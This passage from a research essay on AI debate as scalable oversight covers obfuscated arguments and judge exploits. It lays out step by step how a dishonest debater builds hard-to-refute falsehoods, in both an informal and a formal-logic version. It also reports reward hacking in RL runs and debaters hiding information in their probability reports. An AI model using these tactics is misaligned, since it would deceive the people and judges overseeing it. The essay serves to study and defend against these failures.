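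With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, Bob catches a false answer in at least one of every 64 debates on average. Two hundred repetitions would catch a liar about 96% of the time. An honest Alice with a sturdy enough argument never loses, so repetition does not hurt her. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best policy whatever the other side does. This holds for every question that has a suitable argument, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over questions. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, but their results are proofs and do not test this.

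They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for individual verdicts. If a conclusion needs all of its hundred subclaims to be true, each of those needs a hundred more, and so on for three levels, verifying the conclusion would take on the order of a million checks.

In 2025, Barnes described the hope that honest debaters seldom depend on arguments like that, because the honest side can usually win with a compact and stable argument for anything the debaters know. Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find and gave one from Christiano, unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translated sentence. The model's translation of a sentence may rest on patterns in a vast amount of text, with no short argument for it that a person could check.

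Barnes acknowledged that such cases might be relatively rare and doubted that the recipe for obfuscated arguments works on every claim. The honest players in the physics debates may also have used poor tactics, since they could perhaps have built more stable cases from independent lines of evidence. Kovařík and Carey give some theoretical support for this approach. When the facts in their model are independent pieces of evidence, both debaters have the same single best answer, and neither gains by speaking last. That answer can still be wrong if time runs out while one side has much more evidence left to present.

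Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in January 2021 that the physics results were not too discouraging. The puzzles are meant to be counterintuitive, and some of them confuse people with doctorates in physics. Someone who can solve a puzzle one way often can't evaluate a different solution. A few weeks of practice might have been enough for experts to refute the misleading arguments. Ngo also thought the OpenAI team was asking too much by wanting debate to bring out everything a model knows, since even people who are trying to help can't put much of their knowledge into words. Debate would still be useful if it brought out some of that knowledge, and avoiding a catastrophe may require much less than settling every subtle question.

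Ngo's point about expertise is a good reason not to generalise from those debates to subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. It is less reassuring for the questions where people would most want superhuman help, because some of those will be near the limit of what the debaters understand.

Rohin Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, was undecided when he summarised the problem in early 2021. He thought obfuscation could become a problem in practice, but that the methods researchers use to make models robust might also deal with it. He was confused about how the two would interact and wanted to see more work.

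### The comparison with human debate

People have argued for thousands of years, and the truth does not reliably win. A false claim may be much shorter than its correction, and an opponent can attack every sentence of the correction. Greater skill on both sides doesn't necessarily help, because if a judge finds some false arguments more persuasive than the correct replies, better debaters will be better at finding those arguments.

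The early OpenAI experiments fit this objection. Barnes and colleagues found that free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The debaters often repeated the most compelling parts of their cases instead of narrowing their disagreement. A dishonest debater could also divide a problem in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that framework. The honest side seemed to do worse when it had to attack the other side's framework instead of presenting its own.

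Defenders of debate reply that ordinary human debates lack the rules that are supposed to make honesty win. Competitive debaters lose credit for leaving an argument unanswered, which favours making many arguments quickly, but in AI debate, exposing one flaw is enough to win. Barnes and colleagues also had both sides present their cases at the same time, so neither could set the framework alone. Irving and colleagues thought courts were a more useful comparison than competitive debates, because expert witnesses explain technical details to judges and juries who lack their knowledge.

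Ngo added that people aren't good enough at debating for one exchange to reveal much about the arguments they didn't make. A game between two very strong Go players, by contrast, is good evidence about the moves they avoided, because they would have played those moves if the moves had been better. A fairer human comparison would be a debate in which each side could consult a large team of experts before every statement. Chance mistakes would still decide some debates, but a developer can run an AI debate many times.

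Ngo's rough summary of history is less encouraging. He wrote that people gained little knowledge from thousands of years of debate, except in mathematics, until they also began to test empirical predictions. He concluded that debaters should be able to make such predictions, which might clear up much verbal confusion. But his summary is also a reason to doubt debates without empirical predictions, and the original debate game has no step for running experiments.

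The reply works best against evasive and ambiguous arguments, which the new rules were designed to prevent, and less well against obfuscation, which Barnes and Christiano encountered with those rules already in place.

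## The case that debaters reach cheaper failures first

A debater can win without being right or making an argument that nobody can refute. If the judge tends to believe confident speakers, sounding confident may be enough. Tactics that win by triggering an error by the judge are called judge exploits. Some researchers expect debate training to teach these first, and so think that planning for a worst-case debater means preparing for the wrong failure. Kenton and colleagues similarly think that debaters will hack the judge by default.

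Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior a model already produces, so it initially favors judge exploits, such as confident, long-winded writing, over obfuscated arguments. Language models are trained on a great deal of such writing and produce some of it by chance, but they will rarely produce a good obfuscated argument that way.

### A simple growth model

A small calculation makes the argument more exact. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let *p* be the share of a model's arguments that use some tactic when training begins, and let *a* be the extra reward that the tactic earns compared with ordinary arguing. Suppose that each unit of training multiplies the odds of the tactic by *eᵃ*. The tactic then takes over half of the arguments after a time of about

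*t* ≈ ln(1/*p*)/*a*.

The learning rate sets the unit of time, so a higher rate means fewer updates per unit. Suppose a judge exploit appears in one argument in a hundred and has an advantage of 0.2. It needs about 23 units to become common. If obfuscation appears in one argument in a million, it needs about 46 units, even with a larger advantage of 0.3.

The formula comes from the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In this equation, a behaviour's share grows at a rate equal to its own reward minus the average reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) studies a toy model that mixes several fixed behaviours in adjustable proportions. The replicator equation describes this model exactly if training uses the natural gradient, an update rule that corrects for how strongly each parameter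 affects the output probabilities. Under the ordinary gradient, a behaviour's score also rises in proportion to its current share, so a rare behaviour grows very slowly at first. Solving the paper's equation for the two invented tactics gives about 270 units for the judge exploit and about 1.7 million for obfuscation. Only the ratios can be compared with the earlier results, because the units differ. Obfuscation takes twice as long as the judge exploit under the natural gradient and about 6,000 times as long under the ordinary gradient.

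Neither rule describes a large language model closely. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the replicator equation for its own analysis but calls it an idealised simplification, chosen because it is easy to solve. Comparing the two rules still shows that the size of the delay depends heavily on training details that a debate theorist would normally ignore.

The formula also assumes that the advantages stay constant and that the tactics don't interact, and both assumptions are doubtful. In self-play the opponent is learning too, so a critic may get better at answering one tactic but not another. If both debaters flatter the judge equally, neither gains an advantage, but a debater who stopped would lose.

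A debater might combine the tactics in one emphatic, obfuscated argument, in which case each spreads at its own pace and the figure of 46 stands. If an argument can use only one of them, obfuscation has to displace arguments that already exploit the judge. Its advantage over those is only 0.1, so it overtakes them at about 92, and it might not survive that long. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar equations for language models that learn from automatically checked answers, and concludes that training can discourage less general strategies even when they lead to correct answers. Early, clumsy obfuscation could die out in the same way if it earned less reward than arguments that exploit the judge.

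On the other hand, some judge exploits might make obfuscation more common. A judge who likes long arguments encourages debaters to write more steps, and a mistake is harder to find among more steps.

### What experiments show about timing

The clearest test of the ordering comes from mathematics problems. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained a model on problems whose prompts gave away the answer. The easiest version stated the number, and harder versions made the model work it out from a short calculation of up to three steps, such as 3×3+3 for 12. When the prompt stated the number, the model reached nearly the highest possible reward within a few training steps. Each extra step of calculation slowed its learning, but all the runs ended with almost the same reward.

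This is good evidence that models learn harder exploits later, but still learn them. It is weaker evidence about how exploits compete, since each run offered only one. A three-step sum is also much simpler than an argument whose flaw an expert can't find.

Doing the task honestly may be the easiest thing to learn. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) follows a model that learned from a flawed automatic check. Sound solutions were the most common at first. Solutions that passed the check but only partly did the task then became more common, and outright cheating became the most common in the last sixty training steps, reaching about 65% of outputs. The model showed signs of recognising how the check worked at around step 47, but did not reason much about exploiting it until around step 103. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told their proposer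 to give wrong answers. Training taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and they suspect this was the easier way to win.

However, a tactic's starting share does not determine when it becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems and recorded when at least half of a model's outputs exploited a loophole. Some models that cheated more at the start took much longer to reach that point than models that had hardly cheated. The timing also varied widely for the same starting model, depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each one. Cheating became common sooner when models made more attempts per problem or moved from easy problems to hard ones. To predict the timing, Deng and colleagues had to model how a habit learned on one problem spreads to others, which the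 simple formula leaves out.

Their runs averaged about 59,000 outputs each, so a tactic that stayed at its starting share of one in a million would appear in only about 6% of runs of that length. A tactic that never appears cannot earn a reward, but the growth model ignores this because it treats shares as smooth quantities. Obfuscation would then have to become more likely through related habits that training strengthens for other reasons.

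### How the worst case can overstate the risk

Developers may stop training before the most rewarding strategy becomes common. In the invented example, when each tactic spreads at its own pace, a run that ended after 30 units would leave about 80% of arguments exploiting the judge and fewer than 1% obfuscated. A theorist who looked only at the most rewarding strategy would have wrongly predicted that obfuscation would be the main problem.

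Training can also plateau. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models that trained on easier programming problems cheated less. To test whether cheating was just slower to develop there, the researchers doubled the runs from 400 steps to 800, but the rate of cheating hardly changed. In Kenton and colleagues' debate runs, the critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of training and the proposer after about 40%. The team checked this by playing each version of one against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. They did not see the players cycling between strategies.

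Training can even fail to change a model much. The provers that Guan and Hou trained stayed close to their starting policy, so they had little chance of discovering an elaborate deception.

A plateau in win rates is good evidence that the tactics a model commonly tries have stopped raising its win rate, but a tactic it has almost never tried could still be becoming more common. In the growth model, obfuscation stays below 1% of arguments for the first 30 of its 46 units, then climbs from 1% to half in about 15. A developer who measured win rates during those first 30 units would see nothing unusual.

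Prover-estimator debate rejects honest arguments that are too delicate. If obfuscation does arrive too late to matter, a developer might accept that loss to prevent a failure that training would never have reached, while the judge's ordinary weaknesses remained.

### How it can understate the risk

The name "worst case" is a little misleading, because the proofs cover the worst debater but assume a fairly good judge. They also assume that the debaters know much the same things. Commenters on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, questioned both assumptions.

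Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if human judges had a systematic bias, such as rating any claim with a negative tone as improbable. The prover can word its subclaims to exploit this. The estimator might defend itself by predicting the judge's biased answers and giving those as its probabilities, but those answers may be inconsistent. For example, a judge might think it likely that a bridge is safe, and also unlikely that the bridge has no dangerous defects. The prover can attack the estimator for inconsistency if it copies both answers, or, if it gives consistent probabilities, steer the debate to the claim on which the estimator and the judge disagree.

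Irving agreed that this was a big issue. He replied that debate is a shortcut for a much larger computation, in which people would examine every branch of an argument instead of only the one the debaters choose. Its safety therefore depends on whether the full computation would give safe results despite small disturbances, and on whether debate training produces something close to it. Biased judges can make the full computation's results unsafe, and then a proof that debate imitates it well would not show that debate is safe.

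*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The debater who attacks a claim may overrule the human answer on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater can win only with an argument that still holds when that fraction of human answers is wrong. One reader objected that the attacker could overrule every answer relevant to the debate, since the relevant questions are a tiny share of all possible questions.

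The post itself raises a more serious difficulty, which is that the size of the small fraction depends on which questions are counted. A judge might be wrong about 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask, but trained debaters choose what to ask and might concentrate on that 1%. The judge could then be wrong most of the time in debates. Training rewards a debater for finding such questions, just as it does for finding an obfuscated argument, and finding the questions may take much less skill.

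The other assumption in Brown-Cohen and Irving's setting is that the estimator knows what the prover knows. A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is but the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the theory gives both sides the same heuristics and similar computing power. If the estimator can also see the prover's thoughts or context, he expects that the prover can't hide things from it. A stronger or very different prover, however, could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

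A flaw that only the opponent misses should be easier to build than one that nobody can find, so debaters should reach it first. The prover can plant a mistake on purpose, keep track of it and lead the debate away from it. Using one model for both roles gives the players similar abilities, but it does not let them read each other's reasoning, which was private in the runs by Kenton and colleagues. In their preliminary runs with critics that did not learn alongside the proposer, debate matched or did worse than training without a critic.

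A debate protocol can pass every theoretical test and still fail both of the checks that Elasky and colleagues recommend before using debate on a new kind of question. The first is whether the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. The second is whether the judge verifies the critic's claims instead of taking the critic's word for them.

Worst-case theory is also mostly about false conclusions, but a debate may do harm while reaching a true one. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a protocol in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. The debater can shift each report slightly and still win, using the shifts to convey information about something the judge never asked about. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A debater might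 do this to influence the judge's later decisions. Holland and colleagues show that such strategies exist, but the reward for winning doesn't encourage them, so a model would have to get the hidden aim from somewhere else. Debate training therefore seems less likely to produce these strategies than flattery or bluffing.

### After the obvious exploits are closed

Developers who notice a judge exploit will try to remove it, perhaps by retraining the judge, limiting the length of speeches or telling the judge to ignore emphasis. If honest arguments then earn more reward than anything else the model tries, debate works as intended and the easily reached failures were only temporary.

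Dishonesty may also add little reward. If a proposer already earns 95% of the available reward by solving problems correctly, no dishonest tactic can have an average advantage above 0.05. By the simple formula, a tactic that starts at one in a million would then need at least 276 units. This protection is weakest on difficult questions, where honest answers earn less and the judge most needs help.

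Debaters may instead move to subtler tactics, which would be less welcome. When Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, the critic turned to quibbles about wording and, with the loosest limit, to bold type. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) gives a clearer example from the ice hockey video game NHL26, in which a program learned to score against a computer-controlled goalie. Repeated runs of ordinary reinforcement learning kept finding the same two kinds of shot from similar positions. When the researchers stopped rewarding shots that the program had already found, it discovered eight more. The goalie had these weaknesses all along, but the program had no incentive to find them while the first two kinds of shot worked.

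The growth model gives a similar result. If each argument can use only one tactic and nobody interferes, obfuscation overtakes the judge exploit at about 92 units of time. If developers remove the exploit's advantage at 23 units, when it has just become common, obfuscation makes up more than half of the arguments by about 48, so closing the exploit almost halves the wait. Leaving the exploit open would still be foolish, because its arguments are already misleading the judge. But developers who close it should expect the next weakness to appear sooner and be harder to notice.

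*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems carry out safety research, reviewers correct the mistakes they notice, so optimisation leaves the mistakes they are least likely to catch. An obfuscated argument is an extreme case because even the opponent can't find the flaw. Improving the judge helps only if the improvement addresses this problem. For example, learning to ignore bold type doesn't help a judge find a flaw hidden among thirty steps.

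Worst-case planners can therefore accept the whole ordering argument and reply that obfuscation could still appear later. The toy model supports them. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, if rewards stay fixed and training continues indefinitely, every behaviour that earns less than the maximum eventually disappears, however common it was at first. A strategy that starts at one in a million still wins if it earns the highest reward. Real training runs are finite, and developers change the rewards as they go, so the theorem does not predict that obfuscation will arrive, but it does mean that a low starting share offers only temporary protection.

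The starting share of obfuscated arguments may also rise with each generation of models. A more capable model can write longer and more plausible arguments, so it should produce good obfuscations by chance more often. Meanwhile, developers are removing the easy exploits that debaters used to find first. In the invented example, if obfuscation starts at one argument in a thousand instead of one in a million, debaters reach both tactics at the same time, at about 23 units. If the starting share is any higher, they reach obfuscation first.

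## What it costs to construct a falsehood that is hard to refute

The growth model assumed that one argument in a million would be obfuscated when training begins. That figure was invented, and a realistic one would depend partly on how hard such arguments are to make. Barnes and Christiano thought they were fairly easy to make, and described a method for doing so in 2020.

### The recipe

It goes roughly like this:

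1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Check that the subclaim is substantial. If it is false and the judge accepts it anyway, it should help you support your answer.
4. Check that it sounds like something an honest debater would claim.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
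6. Defend those two claims in the same way, and repeat many times.

Suppose two historians know that a medieval letter is a forgery because its ink contains a modern pigment, and one of them has to argue that it is genuine. The letter mentions a failed harvest in 1312. He claims that the harvest did fail that year and that no forger could have known about it. At least one of these claims must be wrong, since the forger either made the failure up or had some way of knowing about it. The honest historian has never studied medieval harvests, so she can't tell the judge which claim to reject.

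If she challenges the harvest, he replies that grain prices rose that winter and that only a failed harvest could explain the rise. She then has two new claims to choose between, and she knows no more about grain prices than about harvests. She can tell the judge about the pigment, but he can use the same kind of argument to claim that it got there during a restoration.

Barnes and Christiano expected that after enough repetition, the debater would either be defending something true, which is easy, or have collected many false but relevant claims that he is allowed to assume. With enough of those claims, he could defend almost anything.

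### The version in formal logic

They also gave a version in formal logic, where one can prove how well the flaw is hidden. Suppose a debater who has to defend a false statement F picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "A implies F". In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the debater's claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Someone who knows nothing about A can't tell which.

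To defend A, he picks another even-odds statement, B, and claims "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". There are four cases:

| A | B | B implies A | (B implies A) implies A |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | **false** | true |
| false | false | true | **false** |

If A is true, both new claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. He defends "A implies F" in the same way, with a new statement C. There are now four claims, each equally likely to be the one that is false. The same thing happens at every later level, because a true claim always splits into two true claims and a false claim into one true and one false. However far the debaters go, exactly one claim at the bottom of the tree (one "leaf") is false.

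After ten levels there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. A judge who checks 50 different leaves at random has a 4.9% chance of finding the false one. After twenty levels there are more than a million leaves, and 50 checks would find the false one about once in 21,000 attempts.

The dishonest debater's work grows much more slowly. Writing out the whole ten-level tree would take 1,023 statements like A and B, but a debate follows only one path down the tree, so he has to supply about ten, or about twenty for a twenty-level tree. He never needs to know where the flaw is, so he doesn't have to solve any hard problem, just as the dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example can choose X without being able to factor anything.

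A language model could read 1,024 short claims quickly, so the construction is a threat only when the argument is too long to write out and check in full.

The formal version also has an obvious weakness, because its ten statements need not have anything to do with F. "B implies A" means the same as "A or not B", and "(B implies A) implies A" means the same as "A or B". Rewritten this way, and given that F is false, each leaf just denies that the ten statements are true and false in one particular pattern. There are 1,024 possible patterns and one of them is correct, so one denial is false. Ten coin tosses would do as well as any other statements, and the same tosses would support any other false claim. A judge who noticed this would reject the argument. The proof shows that it is possible to hide a flaw this well, but the resulting argument gives nobody a reason to believe F. The informal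 recipe avoids the problem by requiring relevant and substantial subclaims that sound honest, which are much harder to find than coin tosses.

### How much knowledge defeats it

The proof assumes that, at each level, the honest debater can only guess which branch contains the flaw. If she instead picks the right branch with probability *q* at every level, she reaches the flaw after *d* levels with probability *qᵈ*.

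| Accuracy per level (*q*) | Chance of finding the flaw in ten levels | Levels needed to keep that chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 13 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 459 |

Fairly modest knowledge is therefore enough to defeat a ten-level argument. In the earlier payoff example, an honest debater's advantage over an obfuscator was half the chance of finding the flaw. This is about 17 percentage points when *q* is 0.9, but only about 0.05 points when *q* is 0.5. A dishonest debater can compensate by adding levels, but each one requires another plausible subclaim, and a 44-round debate would be very long.

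The honest debater's accuracy probably varies from level to level. If she has to guess at the first five branchings and is 99% accurate at the next five, she finds the flaw only 3% of the time, almost entirely because of the five guesses. The physics trees may have been like this, since nothing at their early branchings showed which half contained the mistake. A reader of the tree about a ball on a string noticed that the honest debater gave the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false, which corresponds to *q* = 0.5. But this is a single tree, built by people who were trying to make the flaw hard to find.

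Such subclaims may be scarce because the recipe's requirements conflict. A subclaim has to be relevant to the question, but both debaters know enough about the question to be sure that the answer is wrong, and that knowledge will often give them some information about the subclaim too. The honest historian couldn't spot the false claim because her evidence of forgery was a pigment, which had nothing to do with harvests. If she had instead discovered the forgery by comparing the letter with records from 1312, she would have spotted the claim at once. Barnes and Christiano recognised that obfuscation works only if the argument is structured very differently from the concepts that led the debater to the right answer.

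Barnes's 2025 doubt that the recipe works on every claim rests on fairly weak assumptions, which Barnes did not spell out, about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. It would be enough to assume that debaters usually know a little about any claim that bears on a question they understand. As the table shows, this knowledge need not be very good, provided they have some at nearly every level.

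An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors, but a commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly suspected that it may often be hard in other subjects, and that people may be able to tell when it is hard. The commenter suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing to see what gets in the way.

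The reply was that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common. A debater asked for the best bridge design can offer the best one it has found while suspecting that more work would turn up a better one. An opponent with more time or computing power can usually win such a debate, and developers can check whether the verdict changes when they give one side more resources. Factoring is different because the gap between knowing nothing and finding a factor is very wide. Extra effort raises *q* in the bridge case, but in the factoring case *q* stays at about 0.5 unless the effort is enormous. How hard it is to obfuscate depends heavily on how many ordinary questions resemble factoring, which is unknown.

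### Computing, discovering and executing

People who call obfuscated arguments easy or hard to construct may be referring to different things: the computation a debater needs to produce one argument, the trial and error it takes to discover the method during training, or the skill a debater needs to apply the method across many subjects.

Constructing such a falsehood takes little computation. At each level, the debater has to find a subclaim and judge whether its opponent could settle it. Self-play makes this judgement easier because the opponent is a copy of the same model. If the debater can't tell whether a subclaim is true, its opponent probably can't either without more effort. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when the author and reviewer of code come from the same model family, they tend to have the same blind spots, so the chance that both miss an error is close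 to the chance that a single model misses it. For example, if each misses 30% of errors, both would miss 9% if their misses were independent and 30% if their blind spots were identical. The paper does not measure this effect. *QED* (2026) reports a similar problem in a system that writes proofs for open mathematical problems. At first, one model wrote each proof and then checked it in a separate session, but it often missed subtle flaws in its own work, so the developers switched to a more independent checker.

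A model might be able to learn obfuscation gradually, which looks easier than finding the whole recipe at once. In the payoff example, if the honest opponent can only guess at each branching, a liar wins 25% of its debates with one level of obfuscation, 37.5% with two, about 44% with three, and just under 50% with ten. Each added level earns more reward, so training could teach a model that already defends false answers to obfuscate one level at a time. The incentive is much weaker if the opponent can do better than guess. When *q* is 0.99, the first level raises the liar's win rate from zero to half a percent, and each later level adds slightly less. A model that is free to choose its side could also win 50% by telling the truth. The gradual route therefore matters most for models that must defend a false claim, such as a critic that has to attack correct answers, and for models that are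 sincerely mistaken. How often a model tries obfuscation depends on its behavior at the start of training.

The physics debates dealt with short puzzles in one subject, so we can't infer from them that debaters could construct obfuscated arguments reliably. A trained debater would also have to find suitable subclaims in medicine, law or software.

The method tolerates some mistakes. If the opponent can tell which branch contains the flaw at one of ten branchings and must guess at the other nine, her chance of finding it only rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512. A liar is in more danger from an opponent who knows a little about everything, or who happens to recognise the false claim itself. Obfuscation should therefore be easiest in subjects where a conclusion depends on many separate facts that neither side can easily look up, and harder in programming, where a critic can often run the code.

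### Errors that strong models miss

If well-hidden flaws are easy to make, some should occur by accident. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that mathematicians have believed some wrong proofs for years. Language models now write many proofs and programs that other models check, and the results give a rough idea of how often a capable critic misses an unintentional mistake.

Models do produce arguments for false conclusions. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that when the 2025 benchmark BrokenMath gave models false theorems to prove, the strongest model tested produced a confident "proof" about 29% of the time. That figure doesn't show how hard the mistakes were to find.

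*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. The researchers collected 888 proofs that models had written for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, had experts mark the errors, and asked several models to judge the same proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 27% of the invalid proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted about half, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62%. Some models rejected invalid proofs without giving a sound reason. When the researchers excluded those rejections, even the best model caught only 56% of the invalid proofs.

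Models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones, which is good news for debate, but the two skills did not match closely. Only 2% of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, yet 22% of the invalid proofs it accepted had them. So a model may miss a type of mistake that it rarely makes. The test was harder than ordinary checking because the researchers deliberately kept proofs on which an automatic checker had given inconsistent verdicts. Newer models have since overtaken all the models tested.

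The results for code are similar but harder to interpret. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a web framework. All the changes passed the original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter ones. At low effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes. At high effort, it accepted 45%, and the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models accepted 49% and 51%, even though all three could run the code and write their own tests. However, for 32 of the 55 changes classed as wrong, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so a reviewer who accepted one of them might have been right.

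These rates are high for anyone who relies on AI review, but they are far below what obfuscation requires. A critic that catches between 40% and 70% of wrong arguments gives a debater a strong incentive to argue correctly, whereas the ten-level argument in the formal example would escape a guessing opponent 99.9% of the time. But the averages may hide a lot of variation. Some wrong arguments are probably much harder to refute than others, and debate training would reward those.

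### When a more careful search succeeds

When a critic misses an error, it matters whether more effort would have found it. For example, *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) uses AI systems to prove a conjecture in number theory that had been open for more than fifty years. Chi had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 check a draft of the proof twelve times, and none of the checks found a mistake. Liu then checked it with the program OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which found a false claim that affected three places in the proof. OSVerify also suggested how to fix them, and the theorem still holds.

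*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, which splits a proof into halves and splits those again. A model looks for possible errors in each piece with the whole proof in view, and a second step judges separately whether each alleged error is real and serious. The paper compares this with asking a model to judge the whole proof sixteen times and counting the votes. On research-level problems, with a deliberately weak model and at most 5% of valid proofs rejected, voting caught 36% of the invalid proofs and OSVerify caught 58%.

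More votes helped only up to a point. A model that rereads a whole proof may keep missing the same mistake, but it is much better at deciding whether a particular alleged mistake is real. This suggests that many missed errors are hard to locate but fairly easy to recognise. In all eleven OpenAI preprints it reviewed, OSVerify also found mistakes that the company's internal models had overlooked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held there too.

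Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a case closer to obfuscation. GPT-6 Pro wrote a proof of a conjecture in representation theory, and OSVerify found a major error in it. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. Liu helped to develop OSVerify and presumably chose examples in which it did well, so they don't show how often this happens. He also reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Within days, a sign error led to the withdrawal of three and fourteen more needed revision, though these numbers include only mistakes that were found quickly.

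Other work suggests that finding a flaw depends heavily on the method of checking. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), ordinary checks with GPT-5.4 missed the flaws in ten invalid proofs, and checking one sentence at a time did no better. A stricter step-by-step procedure found the fatal flaw in all ten, although it also rejected three of eleven valid proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that even small models can find errors reliably if given a varied set of instructions for finding them.

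Using different models also helps find errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had removed information instead of inserting a mistake. Omissions may be an easy way to weaken an argument without leaving a false sentence for the opponent to point to. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter in a debate because a critic that objects to everything does little to help the judge find the real errors. A critic in self-play also has no second, different model to help it unless the developers provide one.

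Making an argument longer hides its flaws less than one might expect. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on proofs written in simple logical steps. The task was not trivial, since DeepSeek-Reasoner accepted about half of the faulty proofs, but Gemini 3.1 accepted none. For the best models, proofs of up to a few hundred steps were not much harder to check than short ones. When a critic can settle each step on its own, a dishonest debater gains little from adding more steps. An obfuscated argument needs subclaims that remain uncertain even when the opponent examines them directly.

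None of these studies could have found an obfuscated argument in the strict sense, because each counted only errors that somebody had planted or eventually located. Clearer evidence would be a strong argument for a conclusion known to be false, in which careful critics still can't find the mistake. Barnes's debate with herself about the two water pipes is one possible case, though an expert with more time might have found the flaw.

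During training, however, a flaw can go undetected simply because finding it takes longer than the critic has for one debate. Liu estimates that OSVerify takes between one and five hours to check a paper or a proof. That is a short time for checking a famous conjecture, but it adds up to a great deal of computation if a training run needs many thousands of debates. A developer who gives the critic only a few minutes would reward some arguments that a critic with more time could have refuted, and those are much easier to make than arguments that nobody can refute.

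## Whether honest answers are simpler and easier to keep consistent

Obfuscated arguments could be easy to produce and still be rare after training, if honesty is easier for a model to learn. When several behaviours earn about the same reward, a training method is more likely to produce some than others, a tendency called its inductive bias. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and honesty is arguably the simpler way to debate.

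Suppose two debaters disagree about why a warehouse burned down. The honest one blames faulty wiring. If the judge asks when the lights went out or where the smoke first appeared, she answers from what she knows about the fire, and her answers are consistent because they describe the same real events. The dishonest one blames an arsonist. He needs the same knowledge, at least to avoid claims the judge can easily disprove. He also has to invent a culprit, remember that he said the culprit arrived at nine, and check every new answer against his earlier ones. A network that learned his strategy would need everything hers requires, plus some way of keeping the false story consistent.

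This argument would matter most where the incentive to be honest is weakest. In the earlier payoff example, obfuscation wins almost as often as honesty when opponents rarely find the flaw, and even a mild inductive bias toward simple solutions could outweigh that small difference. But that bias isn't reliable when a complicated strategy earns clearly more reward than a simple one.

### Cross-examining a saved copy

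Debate rules can make a false story harder to maintain. One rule from the physics debates lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent and quote the answers to the judge. Barnes and Christiano call this cross-examination, and they meant it to stop dishonest debaters from later changing the meaning of ambiguous statements.

In the warehouse debate, the dishonest debater might say that the arsonist "came in at the back". He will want this to mean the loading bay if the debate turns to the alarm on the back door, and the back door if it turns to the guard at the loading bay. His copy has to choose one without knowing which is in dispute, so it will sometimes contradict him. He can prevent this by settling every such detail in advance, but then the honest debater can go straight to the false one.

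Even occasional contradictions are likely to surface under long questioning. If a made-up story contradicted itself on one question in twenty, forty independent questions would expose it 87% of the time. Barnes and Christiano also showed that cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes claims whose full proofs are exponentially long. Like the original result, this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

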